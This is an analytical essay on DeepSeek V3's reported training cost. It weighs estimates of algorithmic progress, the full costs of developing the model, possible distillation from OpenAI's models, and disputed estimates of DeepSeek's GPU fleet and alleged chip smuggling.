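V3's pre-training took roughly an eleventh of the FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability had already been falling fast for years. V3 used about as much computing as that trend would predict from the best American models of early 2024, but far less than it would predict from Llama, the strongest earlier model with open weights.

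### How fast the computing needed falls

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress. A method that halves the FLOP needed to reach a certain level of ability also lets a developer train a better model with the same amount of computing. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's overview of the research, instead uses the term "software progress", because much of the improvement may come from better training data.

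An important estimate from before V3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and looked at how well each model predicted the next token. They started from a known formula for how the prediction error falls as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grows. They then let every parameter and token count for more each year:

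effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The best-fitting values of a and b measure the progress. Training FLOP are proportional to N × D, so adding a and b gives the growth rate of "effective" computing. Effective computing doubled every 8.4 months, so the FLOP needed for a given error fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

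This method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. Epoch AI calls that "clearly false" and reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that progress could be up to nine times slower than it estimates. The assumption is a particular problem for judging V3, because the question is whether one developer was ahead of the others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with benchmarks instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single ability score C for each model. They related this score to the model's training FLOP, F:

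C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. But k is so uncertain that their range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year.

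MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, measured how much the minimum computing used to reach each of several ability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and the weighted average was about sixtyfold. This measures how quickly followers can repeat a leader's result with less computing. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

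V3 was also a follower, so MIRI's measure suits it in some ways. But the rates at individual ability levels ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. MIRI also used data on later DeepSeek models, so its estimate is not an independent standard for judging DeepSeek.

### Where the gains come from

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can mislead if the gains depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the improvements made little difference, and together they cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

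Two other changes saved more computing in larger runs. These were the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year, by extrapolating to the large runs of 2023. They attributed 88 per cent of the saving (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. The extrapolation is long because their own runs were far smaller than those of 2023.

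Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured rate depends on the architecture used as the baseline. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more computing every year, efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts reduces the computing needed by a constant factor of about two. That factor, taken from earlier research, is much lower than the sevenfold saving that Sanderson and colleagues prefer. V3's mixture-of-experts design might therefore explain anything from a small part to most of its elevenfold advantage over Llama.

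Better data may explain much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training texts from the same years. Over that period, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by only 1.57-fold a year, but some improvements probably help only in bigger runs, and the experiment's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 300,000 times less than V3. DeepSeek released V3's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders can't repeat this experiment for V3.

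Epoch AI uses V3 to show why the high estimates are puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before V3, so if the computing needed fell tenfold each year, V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Yet the two designs do not look that different. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing benefits of scale probably explain much of the gap. Its best guess is still a tenfold yearly fall, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

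| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments, designs and data from 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction errors of 231 models, 2012–2023 | About threefold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of 179 models | About sixfold |
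| Epoch AI | Judgement based on the available estimates | About tenfold |
| MIRI | Least computing used per ability level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### Amodei's argument

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues cited a fourfold yearly fall and attributed a tenfold figure to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. But Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week. The tenfold fall in his essay is in the price users paid. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about a tenth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 had 15 months earlier.

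The prices users pay for models are weak evidence about the computing needed to train them. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that several estimates of algorithmic progress, at three- to fourfold a year, only appear to agree, because some are about training models and others about running them.

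Amodei based his case on a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's to train". Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, so he put the gap at 7 to 10 months. With costs falling fourfold a year, he expected an equally good model to be three to four times cheaper by then. He also judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet that Anthropic could have matched it with about half the computing it used for Sonnet. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that a cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal, and he called V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

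The eightfold figure somewhat favors his argument because it assumes a full year's decline in costs. At a rate of fourfold a year, costs would fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, or 4.5 to 6.3 with his allowance for V3's weaker performance. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3's expected training cost would be $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is near the middle of that range. "On trend" therefore seems fair, but "probably not even that" would require Sonnet to have cost less or the gap in ability to be larger than he allowed.

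Amodei had an interest in V3 being unremarkable, because his essay argues for stronger export controls and an unremarkable V3 made it easier to say that the controls had not failed. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two is his own judgement of a competitor's model. But he accepted DeepSeek's figure, described its innovations as "genuine and impressive", and warned that comparing models on a single curve is crude.

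### Working through the comparison

The table below shows what V3 should have cost if it came nine months after Sonnet on the cost curve. It uses three possible values for Sonnet's "a few" tens of millions of dollars, and assumes costs fall either fourfold or tenfold a year. DeepSeek's figure was $5.6 million.

| Cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fourfold, V3 equally good | Fourfold, with Amodei's allowance | Tenfold, V3 equally good | Tenfold, with Amodei's allowance |
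|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $7.1 million | $3.5 million | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| $30 million | $10.6 million | $5.3 million | $5.3 million | $2.7 million |
| $50 million | $17.7 million | $8.8 million | $8.9 million | $4.4 million |

V3 cost between about a third and three times the expected amount, depending on the assumptions. If V3 was as good as Sonnet and costs fell fourfold a year, it cost less than expected in every row. If costs fell tenfold a year and Amodei's allowance is included, it cost more than expected in every row. The dollar figures also depend on the price each company assumed for machine time, and Anthropic's assumptions are unknown.

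Comparing models by FLOP avoids the problem of prices, but it only works when the computing used to train them is known or can be estimated. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a low-precision estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and was weaker than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so a fair comparison has to allow for GPT-4's age and lower capability.

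Ho, Denain and colleagues give GPT-4 an ability score of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97. With their value for k, reaching GPT-4o's level by computing alone would have taken about 2.8 times as much computing as GPT-4 used (e^(0.17 ÷ 0.168)), and reaching the October Sonnet's level would have taken about nine times as much. The next table starts from these amounts and applies the two yearly rates up to December 2024. V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

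| Starting point | FLOP | Expected after a fourfold yearly fall | Expected after a tenfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4, scaled up to GPT-4o's ability | 5.8 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, scaled up to the October Sonnet's ability | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

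If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o, it falls between the two trends, and the implied decline since GPT-4 is about fivefold a year. If V3 matched the October Sonnet, the decline is tenfold a year, at the high end of what people were citing in January 2025. These results are rough. With k taken from a single Llama generation, the factor of nine for the October Sonnet could be anywhere from 6 to 22.

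With Llama as the baseline, V3 used four to six times less computing than expected from either trend. But Llama was well behind the trend. Even if it was as capable as GPT-4o, Meta could have trained it with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what it used, if the computing required had fallen fourfold a year since GPT-4. One commenter on MIRI's analysis described Llama as a model widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing. The elevenfold gap is therefore as much evidence of Meta's inefficiency as of DeepSeek's efficiency.

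### Which benchmarks to believe

V3's results against other models varied by test. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B across the board and compared well with GPT-4o. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, V3 scored 48.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.3. But Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models* notes that V3 trailed the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two other coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults.

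That result fits Amodei's statement that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. Interconnects, which had no stake in Anthropic's success, used V3 daily for a week and found it very capable. It also said V3 seemed to have "more to offer than it delivers", perhaps because its post-training was shallow. V3 reached the top ten of a public ranking based on users' votes. On this evidence, GPT-4o is probably the fairest match for V3 overall, though V3 would rate higher for mathematics and might rate lower for professional programming.

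### What DeepSeek did first

Costs keep falling only if someone finds each improvement and makes it work. Patel and colleagues considered falling costs normal but still credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and ability. They expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. Interconnects judged V3 extremely good for the FLOP spent, probably even compared with some closed models, and thought that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. DeepSeek also did it on chips with slowed links, a difficulty that the FLOP comparison does not measure.

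Some of DeepSeek's best-known work does not explain the low training cost. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, compresses the data that a model stores about the text so far. Patel and colleagues say this cuts the memory needed per query by about 93 per cent, which mainly makes the model cheaper to serve.

DeepSeek also released the model's parameters and a detailed report, which let other developers use the model and copy its methods. Meta and the French company Mistral had released open models before, but none as strong had been trained with so little computing. American companies may well have had similar methods already, but if so, they had kept them private.

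### Why an on-trend result was a surprise

Many observers had assumed that Chinese laboratories were well behind American ones. Suppose someone in December 2024 believed the gap in efficiency was a year. If the computing needed for a given result falls four- to tenfold each year, that person would have expected DeepSeek to need four to ten times as much as a leading American company. A Chinese model exactly on the American trend would then look like a four- to tenfold breakthrough, although the trend had not changed.

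The reactions to V3 fit this explanation. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, wrote on the day of the release that V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tenth of the computing. The lesson he drew was that "Chinese tech" was catching up "cheaper, faster & stronger". Interconnects wrote that DeepSeek had come much further than many experts predicted. Amodei himself said that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected cost reductions, and called this geopolitically significant.

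Outsiders also had little chance to see the trend. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, wrote that this level of ability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", and gave Llama as his example. The more efficient American models would have been a better guide, but their developers did not publish the training costs. When Amodei described Sonnet's training a month later, Willison said he had not seen those details anywhere before.

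## The research and other costs the figure leaves out

The $5.576 million covers about 57 days of computing on 2,048 chips. Before that, DeepSeek had to design the model, test the design on smaller models, prepare the data and pay the people who did this work. DeepSeek described some of this research without giving its cost, and outsiders can calculate a minimum cost from the descriptions. To estimate the rest, they have to rely on what other developers spent.

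### Experiments and failed runs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results for two sets of ablation experiments, which compared smaller models trained with and without a new technique. One set tested multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. The other tested DeepSeek's method for balancing the load between experts. For each technique, the engineers trained a pair of models with 15.7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and a pair with 228.7 billion parameters on 540 or 578 billion tokens.

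These eight runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 per cent of V3's pre-training compute, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Four more runs compared 8-bit with 16-bit training. They bring the total to about 19 per cent, assuming that their models had the same numbers of active parameters as those in the first eight and that no run served in two comparisons. At V3's training speed, that is about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

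The true amount was certainly higher, since papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. DeepSeek did mention one failure. The engineers tried a coarser way of grouping some of the 8-bit numbers, and a 16-billion-parameter model diverged (its training broke down) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. Developers try ideas on small models first because failures there use little computing, and this run used only about 0.1 per cent as much as V3's pre-training.

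Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and trains open models, said that labs usually do thousands of training runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For Tülu 3, a post-training project, his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe, and only the last would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. He guessed that V3's pre-training experiments took 2 to 4 times the computing DeepSeek reported.

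### Designs from earlier models

V3 also reused parts of V2, including its mixture-of-experts design and multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier text. According to Patel and colleagues, a whole team spent several months developing latent attention and used GPU-hours in the process. V3's table leaves out both the staff time and those GPU-hours.

DeepSeek used latent attention in V2, V3 and R1, so V3 should carry some of the cost of developing it, but not all. The exact share is an accounting choice. A company that copies latent attention from DeepSeek's papers pays almost nothing for the invention, while a company that had to invent it would also pay for the ideas that failed along the way.

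### Data, staff, buildings and power

Someone had to collect and filter the 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training. DeepSeek also assembled 1.5 million examples for post-training. An internal version of R1 helped produce the reasoning examples, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the rest, which covered tasks such as creative writing and answering simple questions. Human annotators checked the examples from V2.5. DeepSeek's report credits about 30 people with data annotation.

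Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and suggested that staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year. That is only about $72,000 per author, and Patel and colleagues mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even $10 million is nearly twice the cost of the final run.

DeepSeek's figure prices chips at a market rent of $2 an hour, which has to cover the owner's electricity and data centre. The figure therefore includes power for the final run but not for all the other work. Patel and colleagues estimate the cost of operating DeepSeek's whole fleet at $944 million, on top of their $1.6 billion for servers.

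Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the breakdown of such costs for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They priced hardware by the value it loses during the hours a project uses it, and energy by the chips' power draw and industrial electricity prices. They estimated staff costs by combining author lists with pay data.

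| Part of development cost | Share, counting employees' shares in the company | Share, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff estimates are rough because, for three of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a listed contributor worked between 5 and 80 per cent of full time on the project. They also left out the costs of data-centre buildings and of acquiring data. Still, energy is clearly a small cost, and wages are a large one even at companies with very expensive hardware.

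### What other developers spent on development

The best measurements of development compute come from the Allen Institute for AI, the American developer of the open OLMo models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) reported in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that 813 development runs used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. The whole project therefore took 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters.

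The next generation, Olmo 3, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million GPU-hours in total, according to Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. This was 5.6 times the 1.49 million hours used for the final runs, a ratio more than three times as high as the previous generation's. The researchers attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The ratio was 3.2 for pre-training alone, while development took more than 91 per cent of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage. The researchers separately counted another 4.9 million hours spent generating training data on slower AMD chips.

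Olmo 3 has far fewer total parameters than V3, but its final runs took more than half as many GPU-hours, so the two projects are closer in scale than they look.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its models came to about $500 million, a tenth of the total. The $5 billion estimate draws on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's spending was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. The $500 million covers models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, a window that Epoch AI shifted by a quarter because models come out some time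 after their training. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the likely rental price of the companies' final runs. They estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent in a year and 12.3 per cent of the $216 million Z.ai spent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model and would be 12.2 per cent without it. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the hardware the company owns.

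Anthropic has since disclosed a similar imbalance. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development includes final training runs, however, so these figures don't give a ratio of research costs to final-run costs that could be applied to V3.

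In 2024, Cottier and colleagues used a much lower range, with total computing at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. They relied on older evidence. For example, OPT's developers put the total at roughly twice the largest run, and about 63 per cent of the computing for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, went into smaller versions.

### What the ratios imply for V3

DeepSeek has not published its own ratio, so the costs in the next table are estimates based on other developers' ratios. Each estimate is V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by one of those ratios and priced at $2 an hour.

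| Basis | Total computing ÷ final runs | V3's development, GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and Meta's general practice | 1.2–4 | 3.3–11 million | $7–22 million |
| OLMo models, up to 13 billion parameters | 1.7 | 4.7 million | $9 million |
| Olmo 3, pre-training only | 3.2 | 8.9 million | $18 million |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 12 million | $25 million |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 5.6 | 16 million | $31 million |
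| Z.ai | 8.1 | 23 million | $45 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | 29 million | $58 million |

The bottom of the range is very unlikely, since DeepSeek's published experiments may already have brought the ratio to almost 1.2. OpenAI's ratio is probably too high. OpenAI was exploring more directions at once, and a company behind the leaders can skip some experiments because it knows what has worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data, found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considered the result inconclusive. V3's post-training was also small, so the pre-training ratio from Olmo 3 is a reasonable lower bound. That leaves a computing cost of roughly $18 million to $45 million, or three to eight times DeepSeek's figure. Adding a year of wages at Interconnects' estimate brings the total to between $28 million and $55 million.

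These amounts measure machine time. Denain and Wu note that chips in research clusters spend more time idle than chips in a final run, either between runs or after failed jobs, so the ratios would be lower if measured in FLOP.

V3's cluster provides about 18 million GPU-hours a year. Computing worth $18 million to $45 million, including the final run, would have taken the whole cluster 6 to 15 months. DeepSeek released V2 seven months before V3, so unless the total was near the low end, the company must have used other chips as well or started the work before V2 came out.

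Interconnects also put the cost of a year of DeepSeek's operations at about $500 million. That figure covers all of the company's work, so it does not conflict with a development cost of tens of millions of dollars for one model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer pays to generate or buy the outputs, but the cost of the computing used to train the teacher is counted under a different project or in another developer's accounts.

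DeepSeek used its own R1 model as one of V3's teachers. R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so the engineers did not train V3 on them directly. They first trained a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the specialists to check their work as R1 did while keeping their answers short. Finally, they trained V3 on the specialists' best answers.

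V3's table lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, and a comparison with Olmo 3 suggests how much that leaves out. The reasoning version of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took 97,000 GPU-hours of its own post-training and the ordinary version took 7,000, mainly because the reasoning model had to generate many long answers during reinforcement learning. V3 has a similar number of active parameters, and its 5,000 GPU-hours are close to the ordinary version's total. DeepSeek could teach V3 some of R1's reasoning in so few GPU-hours because it had done the compute-intensive work elsewhere.

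If the internal R1 took as much computing as the released one, 147,000 GPU-hours, including it would raise V3's total by only about 5 per cent. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that R1 in turn reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, so adding both projects' costs in full would count some work twice.

DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American recounts media reports from January 2025 suggesting that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 this way. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but did not say how they could tell. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors to use its outputs in this way.

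DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The company says it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it says some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports the same admission from the *Nature* paper, which describes any such use as unintentional.

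V3 therefore probably learned something indirectly from OpenAI's models, but deliberate distillation remains unproven. Interconnects pointed out that ChatGPT's answers are now so common on the web that it is hard to tell the two apart. Denain and Wu cite a later disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, more than DeepSeek or another Chinese company, Moonshot. This implies that Anthropic accused DeepSeek as well, but it is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3.

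If DeepSeek did buy answers from OpenAI, what it paid for them belongs in V3's development cost. The cost of training the OpenAI model that produced them does not, because OpenAI had paid it anyway, but it affects what V3's low cost implies for other developers. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. A model that depended on GPT-4's answers would be cheap only because OpenAI had already spent that money, and a developer without access to a model like GPT-4 could not expect to match the cost.

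### Whether the figure misled

Critics base their case partly on the report's wording. The abstract of the V3 report says that the model needs "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", with no caveat nearby. The sentence with the dollar figure calls it "our total training costs". DeepSeek meant all the stages of the final run, but readers can easily take "full" and "total" to mean the whole project. Interconnects also suggested a motive, since a company under export controls has good reason to stress how much it can do with little.

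Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out the amount of computing used for R1 because the number would show that the company had more GPUs than its account implied. The number DeepSeek published eight months later was small, which weakens that suspicion, although it also left out most of the experiments.

DeepSeek followed the normal convention in reporting only the cost of final training. Morrison and colleagues, who want developers to report much more, call this "standard practice" in their 2026 paper, and their examples include Meta's Llama reports and their own institute's earlier ones. It is also normal for the hardware to cost far more than the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their estimate for the final run. The same comparison for V3 gives a ratio of eight to eleven.

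The convention also allows a fair comparison when both sides use it. At $2 an hour, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million, against $5.6 million for V3. DeepSeek did not compare V3's $5.6 million, which excludes research, with OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing, and the two figures measure different things.

Even a comparison of two final runs can mislead, because research reduces the computing a final run needs. Suppose DeepSeek's total computing was ten times its final run and Meta's was only twice. The totals would then be 28 million and 62 million GPU-hours, so Meta would have used about twice as much computing as DeepSeek overall, compared with eleven times as much in the final run. Nobody outside the two companies knows the real ratios. The comparison of final runs shows that V3 took much less computing to train once DeepSeek knew how, but it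 doesn't show how much less V3 took to develop.

The charge of deception seems too strong, because DeepSeek showed how it calculated the figure and qualified it in the next sentence, though the company could have chosen its words better. Morrison and colleagues suggest publishing a multiplier for development next to the cost of the final run. Both DeepSeek and Meta could have done that without revealing anything about their methods.

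## How many chips DeepSeek had

The V3 run shows that DeepSeek had at least 2,048 H800s in late 2024, but it sets no upper limit on the fleet.

The table below shows what share of a year's GPU time the training run would have used on fleets of four sizes, assuming that every chip is an H800 and runs all year. The last column shows the share for all of V3's development, assuming it took 8.9 million to 23 million GPU-hours, a range estimated from other developers' ratios.

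| Fleet | GPU-hours in a year | Share used by V3's final run | Share used by V3's whole development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17.9 million | 16% | 50–128% |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 3.2% | 10–26% |
| 20,000 | 175 million | 1.6% | 5–13% |
| 50,000 | 438 million | 0.6% | 2–5% |

Any of these fleets could have done the final run. The development estimate is slightly more informative, since 23 million GPU-hours would keep about 2,600 chips busy for a year, or about 5,200 chips busy half the time. DeepSeek was also working on other models, so it probably had more chips than the V3 cluster, but V3 itself did not require tens of thousands of Hopper chips.

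Serving users also takes chips, and DeepSeek published enough to estimate how many. Around the end of February 2025 it calculated that its models would bring in $562,027 a day at a profit margin of 545 per cent, figures that ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* repeats. At that margin, revenue is 6.45 times cost, so the cost was about $87,000 a day. At DeepSeek's usual $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for about 1,800 chips running around the clock. The company said they were all H800s.

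DeepSeek was at its most popular then. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had written that its daily traffic was much higher than Anthropic's Claude's or Google's Gemini's. The serving chips and the V3 training cluster add up to about 3,900 Hopper chips, or fewer if some chips did both jobs. This total excludes chips used for research, whose number DeepSeek has not published.

### The estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips

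The best-known figure for DeepSeek's fleet comes from Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2024, after DeepSeek had previewed R1, he posted that the company had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". He wanted people to stop assuming that it had only High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. Patel stated the number as a fact, but a profile of DeepSeek from about the same time called it his best guess. He can't have derived it from V3's GPU-hours, because V3 came out a month later.

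Alexandr Wang, the Scale AI chief who had praised V3 on the day of its release, told CNBC on 23 January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and that it could not talk about them because of the export controls. Wang may have had his own source, but his number is the same as Patel's, which was for "Hopper" chips rather than H100s specifically. The difference matters because 50,000 H100s would have been far more powerful than a mixed fleet, and no company in China could have bought them legally.

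Patel and colleagues rejected this version in their report of 31 January 2025, without naming Wang. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, which they said was "not the same as 50,000 H100". They added that DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s. The remaining 30,000 chips were presumably H20s, which fits heise's account of the estimate, with a total of 60,000 GPUs of four kinds including High-Flyer's A100s. The January report is unclear about how many of the H20s had arrived.

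The report put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, without saying how many years of operation that covered. High-Flyer's two earlier supercomputers had cost 1.2 billion yuan, or about $180 million, so the estimate implies that the fund and its founder had since spent several times that amount. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time. That is a lot for a hedge fund to spend, but not impossible. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Liang put in about $3 billion of his own money when DeepSeek raised outside funding in 2026.

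Patel and colleagues were "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, but they wrote only that they "believe" the count of 50,000. At the average of $27,000 per GPU that the $1.6 billion implies, $500 million buys about 18,500 GPUs. Their firmer claim is therefore compatible with a fleet little more than a third the size of the one that made headlines.

### The evidence behind the estimate

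Patel and colleagues gave little evidence for the number. They wrote that Nvidia had produced over a million H20s in nine months, so 30,000 would have been about 3 per cent of the supply. The purchase was therefore possible, but they did not show that it happened. They also mentioned that DeepSeek had boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use. A company that is recruiting has an obvious reason to present its resources favourably, and High-Flyer's A100s would count towards the total. For details, they referred readers to SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, which the firm sells. They cited no purchase records or named informants in their description of the fleet.

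SemiAnalysis may well have had good supply-chain information, which is what its customers pay for. But outsiders cannot check its estimate the way they checked V3's GPU-hours. Other writers mostly repeated the number without adding evidence.

The phrase "access to" also covers more than ownership. DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, so some of the 50,000 may have belonged to the fund, and the phrase could include rented chips.

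The 10,000 H100s are the hardest part to explain. Patel and colleagues said the lag in export controls was the key to how DeepSeek got such a large cluster. That can explain the H800s and H20s, which Chinese companies could buy legally for a time, but not the H100s, which they never could. DeepSeek could have rented H100s abroad, which the rules allowed at the time. Otherwise, somebody must have brought them into China in breach of US rules.

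### Allegations of smuggling

US officials took up that possibility within days of the market fall. On 29 January 2025 Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. Reuters reported the same week that the Commerce Department was looking into whether the company had used restricted chips. In April a House of Representatives committee that investigates China asked Nvidia for records of its sales in Asia.

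Singapore attracted particular attention because Nvidia bills many customers there for chips that it ships elsewhere. In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges were that the men made false statements to the suppliers about who would use the servers.

The most direct accusation came in June 2025, when a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls. The official gave no number and offered no public evidence. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Its papers on V3 and R1 name only H800s and A100s as the chips it used.

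These statements could both be true if DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and had H100s for other work. Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek had used, apparently for its published models, while the official was describing chips DeepSeek had access to. Nvidia also had an interest in the answer, since evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls on its sales.

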